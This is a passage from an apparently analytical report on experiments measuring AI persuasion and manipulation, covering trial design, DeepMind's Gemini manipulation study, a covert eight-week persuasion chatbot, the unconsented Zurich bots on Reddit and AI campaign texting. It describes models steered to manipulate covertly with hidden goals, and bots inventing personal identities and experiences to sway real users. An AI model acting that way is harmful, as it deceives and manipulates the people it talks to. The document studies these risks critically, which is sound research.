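Cheaper AI would have saved little in the recruitment tests, where running the model cost about five cents per conversation and nearly all the rest of the money went to finding and paying people. In the most expensive case, a free model would have lowered the cost per persuaded voter from $74 to $73. Advertising makes up much of the remaining cost, and its price tends to rise before a big election because campaigns bid against each other.

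Cheap models save far more money where the audience is already willing to talk. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, which comes to about £23 in wages for a ten-minute conversation. A campaign that already exchanges text messages with voters could avoid most of that expense by using a model, at a cost of a few pence in computing.

A persuader might also need to reach only a few people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* warns of campaigns aimed at particular demographic or ideological groups. That warning is about whom to approach, so it is compatible with the finding that personal details add little to a model's arguments. But targeting a small group does not make its members more willing to talk. In a district of 75,000 voters, the response rate from Meta would produce about 660 conversations, and a lasting effect of five points would win about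 33 supporters, enough to decide only a very close race. The persuader would do better to pick a group with some reason to reply, such as members of a union or parents at a threatened school.

The reply is more convincing when the target is a few particular people rather than an electorate. A fraudster needs one victim, and a lobbyist may need three members of a committee. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also mention people who audit AI systems and so have to read what a model writes. Actors with targets like these can spend days on each person, although identity checks on messaging platforms may keep a model from reaching them. It is hard to predict from the trials how such attempts would turn out, because a committee member with a record to defend may be much harder to persuade than a panel member who records an opinion on a slider.

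## Making laboratory trials more realistic

A committee member can ignore a lobbyist's chatbot and may suffer the consequences of a bad decision. Neither is true of the driver in the hypothetical road-charge trial. Researchers can add both features to a trial and still assign participants at random, for instance by letting them decline the chat or by putting their own money at stake. Each addition has a drawback, usually a less precise estimate or more doubt about what caused the result.

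### Letting people decline

The mildest change is to let participants leave early. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues allowed this after two turns, on full pay, yet conversations averaged seven turns. Participants in *DeliberationBench* had to send at least two messages and sent 6.6 on average. The researchers take this as a sign that people might have such conversations voluntarily. These averages are decent evidence that a chat holds people's attention once it has begun, but weak evidence that they would have started it unpaid.

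To include that decision, researchers can randomly assign an invitation instead of a chat. Suppose a fifth of the people invited to chat about road charges accept, and that the invited group ends up 1.8 points more favourable than a group that received no invitation. Dividing this intention-to-treat effect by the share who accepted gives the effect on those who chatted:

1.8 ÷ 0.20 = 9 points.

The division works only if the invitation has no effect on people who decline it. Someone who resents hearing from a campaign might turn against the charges without opening the chat, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that change to the conversation.

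In another design, researchers first ask everyone whether they would rather chat about road charges or about cooking. Software then gives some people their choice and assigns the rest a topic at random. Among those assigned at random, researchers can estimate the effect of the road charges chat separately for people who wanted it and people who did not. Suppose a quarter of people wanted it and their views would move by six points, while everyone else's would move by ten. The average effect in an ordinary trial would be nine points. But when people are free to choose, only the quarter who wanted to chat about road charges do so, and the average movement across the whole group is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 points.

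The six-point estimate comes from only a quarter of the randomly assigned participants, which doubles its margin of error. The researchers would need four times as many people to make up for that. Participants also still choose between two paid tasks, whereas at home they could do anything else instead. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, removed this limitation with a chatbot that argued its case only when the topic came up naturally.

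### Reweighting the participants

A trial may also attract a different mix of people from the population researchers want to study. If researchers know how the mix differs, they can correct for it by giving more weight to underrepresented groups.

| Invented numbers | Share of trial | Share of adults | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 80% | 50% | 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 | 10 points |
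| 50 and over | 20% | 50% | 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 | 5 points |

The unweighted effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 points. Weighting each age group by its share of the adult population gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 points.

This calculation assumes that, within each age group, people in the trial respond as people outside it would. Older people who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with chatbots. If other older people would move by only two points, and nearly all older people are outside the panels, the true figure is about six. Researchers can't detect this error by weighting, because the trial includes no older people from outside the panels. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it gives a few participants much more influence on the result. In this example, 2,000 weighted participants give about as much precision as 1,280 unweighted ones would.

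Weighting changes the result only if researchers weight on a trait that affects how much people's views change. Age, sex and education made no real difference in the British trials. Trust in AI did matter in the election trials by Lin and colleagues, but a census does not record it. To weight on it, researchers would need a separate survey of the target population that reaches people who avoid panels.

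Some researchers balance the sample in advance by recruiting to quotas. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) recruited a sample of 811 Americans from Prolific that matched the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Quotas rest on the same assumption as weights, because everyone recruited still belongs to the panel.

A representative sample also can't make up for an unsuitable comparison. Walter used GPT-4o to try to move participants towards a middle position on American support for Ukraine, and polarization was about 20 percentage points lower than in the control group. But the control group's chatbot was instructed to make people more confident in the view they already held, so part of the difference may come from the control group becoming more entrenched. In a second experiment, on immigration, polarization fell by about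 ten points whether people talked to the model, talked to a paid human persuader or read a text. Every group in that experiment received some form of persuasion, and people who started in the middle were excluded, so some of the fall was probably regression to the mean.

### A natural task with something to lose

In a typical trial, people chat with a model only to discuss the researchers' topic. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gave people an ordinary reason to talk to a chatbot. The 2,012 participants, all frequent eBook readers, browsed a real Kindle catalogue and chose one book to receive. Some used a search engine, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others.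 People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine places them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot lists them first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

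The best measure of persuasion is the 34-point difference between the second and third rows, because only the model's instructions changed between them. The difference from the search engine is larger, but it also includes the effect of switching from searching to chatting. When the model persuaded subtly, the effect was only about 40% of the 34 points, so a company that wanted to avoid notice would lose much of the benefit.

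The shopping task also makes demand effects less likely. People who think they are choosing a book have little reason to wonder which book the researchers want them to choose, and only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias.

However, the stakes were small. Participants could swap their book for $1, and 61% to 70% did, with no significant difference between conditions. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuasion created real conviction, because people who had been steered kept their books as often as anyone else. This is a fair argument that participants were not merely being polite. But most participants valued their book at less than a dollar, and people may be much easier to steer when choosing a book they hardly care about than when choosing a mortgage or a candidate. When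 people in the persuasion conditions learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, which was roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

Researchers can also disguise the survey they use to measure opinions. A month after the Ukraine conversations, Walter invited the participants to what looked like an unrelated survey, with a different researcher's name, a new design and filler questions. The effect was still statistically significant. Participants who don't connect the two surveys can't adjust their answers to please the first researcher. However, this method requires a second deception, and 30% of the participants did not take the later survey.

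### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, combines several kinds of realism. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, investing and health. The 10,101 participants came from online work platforms, with 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India.

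About a third of the participants read six information cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal. Under explicit steering, the model was instructed to pursue the goal with particular manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, it was given the goal without being asked to use such tactics, and was instructed not to deceive or make up information.

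Each topic had its own task and its own way to commit money. In the policy task, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or 180 rupees. In the investing task, they believed they were testing a new platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in local currency) between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their strategy. In the health task, they picked a concern such as poor sleep, compared two invented supplements, and could give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply.

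The table compares the conversations with the information cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investing | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held an existing view more strongly | More often | More often, especially with explicit steering | Less often with non-explicit steering |
| Crossed to the other side | More often | More often | More often, but only with explicit steering |
| Agreed to a petition or to see an adviser | More often | No clear difference | No clear difference |
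| Committed money | No clear difference | More often | No clear difference |

A developer who had tested only investing would have concluded that the model changes both minds and spending, but testing only health would have given little cause for concern. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test a model in each high-stakes area where people will use it.

The behavioural results need careful interpretation. Everyone in the policy task saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures on petitions that matched the model's goal. Suppose that 40% of people sign whatever petition they see. If 50% end up on the model's side after reading the cards and 60% after the chat, signatures for that side rise from 20% to 24%, even though the chat made nobody more willing to sign. In the investing task, the staked bonus could double, stay the same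 or halve. If these outcomes were equally likely, staking the bonus would increase it on average, so a conversation that only helped people understand investing could also have led more of them to stake it.

### What the information cards hide

The cards have one clear advantage over a chat about cooking, since people might find similar one-sided reading anyway. But the result depends on how persuasive the cards are. Suppose the model persuades 30% of its opponents to change sides in both investing and health, while the cards persuade 15% in investing and 27% in health. The odds ratios are about 2.4 for investing and 1.2 for health, so the model looks much weaker in health even though it persuaded the same share of people in both.

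The health cards were more effective than the others, possibly because they presented their arguments as reviews from focus groups, while the policy cards imitated search results and the investing cards imitated analysts' opinions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference between topics. Adding a third group that chatted about something unrelated would separate the cards' effect from the model's.

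### Differences between countries

All 12 outcomes, four in each subject, differed between at least two of the countries. India accounted for most of the differences, while Britain and the United States were often similar. Indian participants were more likely to commit money or agree to further action in the policy and health tasks, even though fewer of them came to hold their views more strongly.

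These tests compared how often each outcome occurred, not how much the model raised that rate above the rate for cards. If 20% of British participants sign after reading cards and 30% after a chat, while 40% of Indian participants sign after cards and 50% after a chat, the countries differ greatly but the model adds ten percentage points in both. The stakes also differed, since the Indian bonus was 180 rupees in both the policy and investing tasks, while the American one was $3 for policy and $1 for investing. The study is good evidence that researchers shouldn't assume that people in different countries will behave alike in the same trial, but weaker evidence that the model itself is more persuasive in one country than in another.

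Trials could also test persuasion in more languages. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, ran a study entirely in Hebrew and found that both models and humans could change opinions on disputed civil policies. The study shows that models can persuade people in languages other than English, but with only 200 participants, it can't show whether the effect is larger or smaller than in English.

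### Counting manipulative tactics

The DeepMind study also measured how often the model used manipulative cues, which the researchers call its propensity, separately from how often people changed their minds or acted. Another language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight kinds of cue, such as appeals to fear or pressure to conform. Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

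The policy conversations contained more than three times as many cues but were not detectably more effective. Some kinds of cue, including appeals to fear and guilt, were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while others were associated with more. These correlations don't show which tactics work. A model may put more pressure on people who are already resisting, in which case their resistance explains both the pressure and the poor result. Comparing the two kinds of steering avoids that problem because people were randomly assigned to them, but the instructions also differed in whether they forbade deception.

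A developer therefore can't use a count of manipulative replies to predict how many people a model will influence. A model with a low count may still persuade people effectively with ordinary arguments. The count matters anyway, because Akbulut and colleagues treat an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm even if it fails.

### Ethical limits and refusals

Researchers may not defraud participants or endanger their health to test whether a model could do so. The DeepMind study used fictitious investment funds, supplements and charities, and participants could lose no more than a small bonus. Afterwards they watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz on it. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An ethical experiment can't cause such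 harm, so evaluators have to infer the risk of it from small losses.

The limits can make a model look safer than it is. A fraudster can look for people who are lonely or in debt, talk to them for months and lie freely, while a researcher generally can't do any of this. In their trial on economic misconceptions, for example, DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT not to fabricate evidence or persuade through deception. But people may guard their savings much more carefully than a one-dollar bonus, so a trial with only a small sum at stake could exaggerate the danger.

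Researchers can get around the problem by showing people a harmful approach without exposing them to its consequences. For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) had 4,100 American adults hear recordings or read transcripts of telephone scam scenarios. Nobody lost money, but participants were judging a situation rather than reacting to a caller. People who spot a scam in a questionnaire might still fall for it when a convincing voice tells them their bank account is at risk.

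A model's refusals can also lower the measured effect. Suppose a model declines to argue its side in 40% of conversations and moves people by nine points in the rest. The average effect is 5.4 points. This is the right figure for the product as the company sells it, but someone who removes the safeguards, or uses another model without them, could get the full nine-point effect. Leaving out the conversations with refusals doesn't solve the problem, because the model may refuse more often with certain people or topics, and the remaining participants would then no longer be comparable with the control group. Evaluators who want both figures need to randomly assign people to versions with and without the safeguards.

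Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics kept it close to the text in its instructions during their health task. Participants found it more repetitive and less helpful there than in the other tasks. The weak result in health may be partly because the safeguards worked, in which case it provides little reassurance about a model without them.

### Telephone calls and other voices

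Nearly all the trials so far used text. Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University instead had AI agents telephone people. They recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 and asked what they thought about spending on national defence and aid to the poor, according to *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026). Software then assigned each person one of the two topics and a caller with a male or female voice.

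The voice made no meaningful difference to how persuasive the caller was. Opinions moved more on defence than on aid, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's summary, explains that every caller had the same instructions. This separates the effect of voice from that of word choice, which is hard to do with human speakers because men and women may choose different words. The summary reports that female voices, but not male ones, were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, so an average effect of zero could hide a disadvantage on some subjects.

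Jia's *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* found no single best voice in a field experiment with customers. The caller's gender mattered only in combination with emotional tone, and the effects varied with the product's price and between weekdays and weekends. A trial that uses one voice on one topic therefore can't establish how persuasive AI voices are in general.

The telephone study compared AI voices with each other, so it does not show whether a call is more persuasive than a text chat. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to speak or type to the same model. The study also recruited its participants through a survey company, so it cannot show how many people would stay on the line if an AI called them unexpectedly.

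### Models with no side to argue

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that nobody has told to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* comes closer to this situation than the other trials. In it, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six widely used models, which they were encouraged to treat as discussion partners. 44% said the conversation had changed their views.

Measuring influence is harder when the model has no assigned side. Ratings of the proposals on American politics changed by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 10. This is not comparable to the average effect in the British trials, although both equal 9.4 on a 100-point scale. The American figure includes movement in either direction and careless answers, while the British figure measures only movement towards the model's side, beyond any movement in the control group. The researchers describe the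 American shifts as modest compared with those that models produce when told to persuade.

Because the model had no side to argue for, the researchers compared the average shift in opinion on each proposal with the shift in earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, holds discussions and questions experts. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the chats. People who had chatted about travel did not show this pattern, so it probably came from discussing the proposals. This is encouraging, but it only shows that opinions tended to move in the same direction across many proposals, and a model could still push people the wrong way on one of them. Unlike the polls, the chats did not bring opinions closer together.

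Training may give a model a tendency to argue even when it has not been told to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tests this on models alone, without human participants. Adjusting a model's internal activity towards certain personality traits did not reliably make it try to persuade unprompted, but further training on examples of those traits did. Training on persuasion about harmless topics also made a model more likely to try to persuade on controversial and harmful ones. The results of a trial of unprompted models therefore apply only to the versions tested, because a company could change a model's behaviour by retraining it, without giving it any instructions about politics.

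### Simulated persuadees

Evaluators can avoid most of the ethical limits by having a second language model play the person being persuaded. They can then run thousands of conversations cheaply without harming anyone, but a simulated person may not respond as a real one would.

In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) compared political personas written by language models with data on real people, and ran 1,080 structured dialogues between simulated people with different personalities. The personas matched the broad leanings of each party, but those from the same party were too alike and too stereotypical. The simulated people also changed their beliefs more than real people do.

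Too little variety among the simulated people would matter even if the average effect were right. Suppose that a scam persuades 2% of older people, all of them recently bereaved. If a simulation gives every older person the scepticism typical of their age group, it will find no victims. The simulations did reproduce the patterns that psychological theory predicts, but this is weaker support than it seems, because language models learn from text that includes the theories and could produce those patterns whether or not real people behave that way.

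Simulated people can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial policy conversations alongside their real ones, and Gemini used manipulative cues more often in the artificial ones under both kinds of steering. They think simulated and real participants probably interact with the model differently. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated how often Gemini uses manipulative cues with real people, and could not have reliably estimated how often it succeeds in manipulating them.

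Simulations are better suited to narrowing down what to test. A team with a hundred possible instructions could try them all on simulated people and take the ten most persuasive to a human trial. The trial should also include a few of the rejected instructions, to check whether the simulation ranked them correctly.

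## Field experiments and use in election campaigns

Simulated people can't show whether real people would bring up a subject like road charges with a chatbot. In a preregistered field experiment, Joshua Kalla, a political scientist who also worked on the comparisons of chatbots with campaign advertising, left that choice to the participants. He reported the results in November 2026.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

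The experiment had 3,160 participants and concerned one economic policy. Software randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

- a custom-built chatbot that argued against the person's initial view whenever the policy came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade;
- an unmodified chatbot;
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one conversation plainly devoted to changing the person's mind.

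The first group received covert persuasion, which a persuader slips into a conversation about something else. The third group received overt persuasion, as in most survey experiments.

One overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, those shifts would be about 11 points and one point. On a question about the policy with two possible answers, they were equivalent to 21 percentage points and one percentage point.

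Testing both forms of persuasion in one experiment makes the comparison much stronger. If Kalla had tested only the covert chatbot, critics could have attributed the tiny effect to stubborn participants, a policy on which everyone had already made up their minds, or questions too crude to measure a change. The overt conversation counts against all three explanations because it changed the views of people from the same pool on the same policy. Laboratory scientists call such a treatment a positive control, and they include it to check that an experiment can detect an effect when there is one.

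Comparing the covert chatbot with the British trials would have been less convincing, because those trials used different topics, models and participants. The overt effect is close to the British average of 9.4 points, or about 0.31 standard deviations under the same assumption about spread. The participants therefore seem to have been about as persuadable as people in ordinary survey experiments.

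The two treatments still differed in more than secrecy. The overt conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of an argument the covert chatbot made in the first week. This difference in timing probably explains only part of the gap. In the earlier follow-ups with GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, an overt conversation would have an effect of 0.14 after a month, four times the covert result. The overt conversation also gave people a clearer hint about what the researchers expected, so politeness may account for some of its 0.36 effect.

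Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If each group had about 1,050 people and first and last ratings correlated at 0.8, as in the invented trial of road charges, the margin of error would be about 0.05 standard deviations. The covert effect could then be zero or as large as 0.085, which is still less than a quarter of the overt effect.

### Weak arguments or a rare topic

The covert result is an intention-to-treat effect, so the average includes people who spent eight weeks asking the covert chatbot for recipes and never read about the policy. Dividing this result by the share of people who saw the argument gives the effect on those people, as with an invitation to chat. The shares in this table are hypothetical.

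| Share of the covert group who discussed the policy | Effect on each of them (standard deviations) | Percentage of the overt effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.068 | 19% |
| 25% | 0.136 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |

Every row has the same average of 0.034. If everyone discussed the policy, the chatbot persuaded almost nobody despite eight weeks of opportunities. If only one person in ten did, covert arguments were nearly as persuasive as an overt conversation, and the average is small because the topic seldom came up.

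Under the first of these possibilities, a covert slant would probably be weak on other topics too, but under the second it could have a large effect on a topic that people often ask about. If 60% of users raised that topic and each moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average shift across all users would be 0.2, six times what Kalla found.

The book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much of the group discussed the policy. Every conversation in that experiment was about choosing a book, so every participant encountered the sales pitch, and subtle persuasion had about 40% of the effect of open persuasion. If the same ratio held for political arguments, covert ones would move people by about 0.14, and an average of 0.034 would mean that about a quarter of the group had discussed the policy. But people may be harder to sway on politics than on which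 cheap eBook to choose.

The division assumes that assignment to the covert chatbot had no effect on people who never raised the policy. That is more plausible here than for an invitation, because the covert chatbot should have behaved no differently until the topic came up. A single share also doesn't show how much each person read, since one may have seen a passing remark while another returned to the subject every week. People who bring up economic policy unprompted probably follow politics more than others do, so the result describes them and not the average user.

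Dividing by a small share also magnifies the uncertainty. If 10% of people discussed the policy, a margin of error of 0.05 becomes 0.5, and the estimate of 0.34 would be compatible with both no effect and a very large one. Researchers can get a more precise estimate by comparing people who raised the policy with the unmodified chatbot to people in the covert group who raised it. This comparison is fair if the two chatbots behaved identically until a person first mentioned the policy, because the persuasion then could not have influenced who mentioned it. With the same 10%, the margin would fall to about 0.16.

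None of this is needed to estimate the total influence of such a chatbot on this policy, because the 0.034 figure already averages over people who asked about the policy and people who never did.

### The argument that survey experiments overstate the risk

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users to engage with overt persuasion.

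Premise 1: Survey experiments on chatbots measure the effect of overt persuasion in conversations that researchers arrange.

Premise 2: In ordinary use, a chatbot cannot force anyone to have such a conversation.

Premise 3: When a chatbot argues covertly in conversations that people start themselves, it changes their views far less.

Conclusion: Survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies.

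Premise 1 is true of nearly all the trials that produced large effects. Premise 2 is also true, but the conclusion depends on the stronger claim that few people will voluntarily have an overt conversation. A campaign can start one by texting voters, a pressure group can put a chatbot on its website, and some people enjoy asking a model to argue with them.

Based on the experiment's figures, if 9% of users had such a conversation and it moved each of them by 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect would be about 0.03, the same as that of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1 for a chat had one of any length. This objection therefore has limited force for campaigns that approach strangers, and more for organizations whose members already read and answer their messages.

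The evidence for Premise 3 covers only one policy and one chatbot over eight weeks. The overt group's results show that people could change their minds about the policy, but a subject in the headlines just before a referendum would come up more often. People might also trust a custom-built chatbot less than an assistant they have used for years. A company could also train its assistant to raise a topic unprompted.

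How much the eight-week result understates the effect of a longer campaign depends on how quickly the effect fades. If the effect grew at a constant rate without fading, it would reach about 0.22 standard deviations after a year. If 60% of the existing effect faded each month while new arguments kept arriving at the same rate, it would level off at about 0.04. The earlier follow-ups suggest the second figure is closer, but they tracked single conversations, and the effects of repeated arguments may fade more slowly.

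The covert chatbot argued against whatever view each participant held, so the experiment measures only how well it persuaded people who disagreed with it. A company or government with a political aim would push everyone the same way, and could encourage people who already agreed to vote or donate. As in the petition experiments, measuring attitudes would largely miss this influence.

Even an average shift of one point could matter if the assistant has tens of millions of users. But this shift can't be used to forecast votes, because choices between well-known candidates seem harder to change than opinions on a policy.

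The argument is a valid objection to using a survey result as a forecast for the whole population, but it doesn't justify dividing every survey result by ten. The tenfold ratio compares covert and overt persuasion on a single policy, and someone who has an overt conversation may be persuaded as much as participants in the survey experiments were.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

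Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested models in an even more natural setting by posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not ask the people involved. Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?*

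For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies and used a language model to pick the best one in a tournament. It posted the winner after a random delay, from an account not identified as automated. The treatment had three versions. The first used generic replies. The second tailored replies to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leanings, which other models had guessed from the person's posting history. The third used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum.

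This setting avoids several weaknesses of survey experiments. Posters chose their own topics, took part without payment and could ignore any reply. They did not know researchers were watching, so they had no reason to try to please them.

But persuasion is easier on this forum than on most, because its users have publicly asked strangers to change their minds. They knew the comments were meant to persuade them, but not who was behind them. The experiment tested how well a model can argue with people who want an argument, so it does not show how the comments would affect someone scrolling through Reddit for entertainment.

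The measure of success was the delta, a mark that users award to a comment that has changed their view. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. Accounts posted about 46 comments on average, so if all were equally active, they would have earned one delta for every four to eight comments. But a delta is weak evidence of persuasion. A poster may award one out of courtesy or for a minor correction, or may change their mind without awarding one. Deltas also don't show how far a person's view moved or whether the change lasted.

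The number of deltas also needs a comparison, because some posters would have changed their minds without the AI comment, thanks to other replies in the same thread. Human commenters are not a fair control group, because they choose which posts to answer and some write a single sentence. To measure the effect of the AI comments, the researchers would have had to leave a random set of eligible posts without an AI comment, then check later what all the posters believed. They could hardly have surveyed the posters without revealing the experiment.

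The lack of consent was a more serious problem than the measure. The forum's rules banned undisclosed automation, and some accounts posed as people with particular professions or traumatic experiences. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the posting had ended, and the moderators informed users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the draft paper was no longer publicly available, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

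Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that individual consent may not be enough for such research, because covert bots can also harm a community that relies on its members being real people. They propose consulting the community first and banning bots from posing as people with particular identities. One acceptable design might be to ask forum members to agree that they may encounter AI comments at some point over the next six months. This would preserve much of the surprise, although people who agreed might suspect every unfamiliar account.

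### What the comments can and cannot show

Jaidka and Ahmed used another model, Llama 3.3, to label the tactics in each comment.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the poster | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or study | 74.8% |
| Conceded a point or partly agreed | 72.6% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Mentioned the identity of the poster or people in the discussion | 46.1% |
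| Claimed an identity for the writer | 42.9% |

The fourth and last rows are the most troubling, because a language model has no job or childhood to describe. If the labels are right, the accounts invented personal experience in nearly two-thirds of their comments. They rarely claimed formal qualifications (3.9%), so checking credentials would have caught few of them.

The labels for faulty reasoning are more open to dispute. The model labelled 43.8% of comments as using a vivid case to suggest that something was common, and 40.5% as judging how likely something was by its fit with a stereotype or story. Two people checked 400 of these labels and agreed with about 95% of them. However, Jaidka and Ahmed had revised the labelling instructions using the same 400 examples, so they regard the 95% as an upper limit on accuracy. They also describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, though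 it ranked fifth of eight errors in their counts, at 24.4%.

This analysis describes what the accounts wrote but cannot show which tactics worked. The DeepMind study found that a high count of manipulative tactics does not reliably predict influence.

The archive does not show which model or version of the treatment produced each comment either. If most of the remarks about identity came from the version that used guesses about the poster, they would reflect the researchers' instructions more than any tendency of the models. The tournament also affected which comments are in the archive, which contains only replies that a model judge preferred over 15 others.

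Jaidka and Ahmed compared the comments with earlier research on the forum, which found that most human arguments made no claim to authority. This suggests that the accounts wrote in an unusual style. A better test, as the researchers acknowledge, would compare the comments with human replies in the same threads, because a discussion of constitutional law attracts more citations than one about Costco's roast chicken.

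### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used chatbots openly, or at least legally, before the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes agents that campaigns give approved material and instructions for approaching voters. The agents can hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what people care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used such an agent because he wanted more voters to feel that his campaign had listened to them.

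In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a Republican strategist explained that a human almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The company Convos said its bots answer within 30 seconds in any language. It had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and roughly 50 by July 2026.

The most detailed figures come from Vector Political, a firm that sells the technology and so has an interest in making it look effective. One of its partners told NPR that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts, which is well below the stated reply rate. Perhaps many people received several texts, or the firm counts only longer exchanges as conversations.

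Tadepalli (2026), citing CBS News, writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that one campaign reported replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. The campaign also reported that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

The last row of the next table is a hypothetical calculation. It assumes that only long exchanges have an effect, and that each is as persuasive as the overt conversation in Kalla's experiment, which moved 21% of people on a policy question.

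| For every 100,000 voters texted | One campaign's figures | Vendor's figures, low reply rate | Vendor's figures, high reply rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who reply | 1,700 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Voters who have a long exchange | 170–340 | 500–1,000 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Voters whose opinion changes (hypothetical) | 36–71 | 105–210 | 210–420 |

The campaign counts an exchange as long if it lasted an hour or more, while the vendor counts one as long if it had at least ten texts, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Even the most favourable column gives a shift of 0.4 percentage points among the voters texted, before allowing for any fading of the effect. The true shift could be lower, because people who answer a candidate's text may already support the candidate, or higher, if short exchanges persuade anyone.

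Disclosure could reduce the effect further. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California have to tell people in the first message if they are dealing with a virtual assistant. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a label of that kind made no detectable difference, but disclosing the chatbot's aim did. People may already guess that aim when a text comes from a campaign.

Some people in the industry doubt that using generative AI to communicate with voters is worthwhile or ethical. The head of Peerly, a conventional texting company, told NPR that it is unethical, and that a disclaimer would help but defeat the purpose. A co-head of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, warned that people can provoke a bot into saying horrific things in the candidate's voice. Both companies compete with the AI vendors, so they also have a commercial interest.

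Reply rates measure whether people engage, not whether the conversation changed their views or got them to vote. Campaigns could find out with a randomized trial, since they already have a list of phone numbers and American states keep records of who voted. But randomizing the first text would be very inefficient. Suppose that 1.7% of people reply and that talking to the bot makes each of them ten percentage points more likely to vote. The average effect of texting is then only 0.17 points, and the campaign would need about 1.3 million voters to get a margin of error as small as that effect.

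Because the AI takes over only after someone replies, a better design would randomly assign people who reply to either the persuasive bot or one that politely discusses something unrelated, such as a library's opening hours. With 10,000 replies, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, small enough to detect a ten-point effect easily. The result would apply to the people such a campaign actually reaches, since everyone in the comparison would have chosen to reply.

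### From missing evidence to missing influence

Tadepalli concludes from the midterms that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. Models have beaten expert persuaders in trials such as the contests by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, and any campaign or intelligence agency can use them. Tadepalli argues that if this ability worked outside trials, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no sign of them.

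Failing to find evidence of something is a reason to doubt it only if we would probably have found evidence had it existed. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of influence after looking = odds before looking × (chance of finding nothing if there is influence ÷ chance of finding nothing if there is none).

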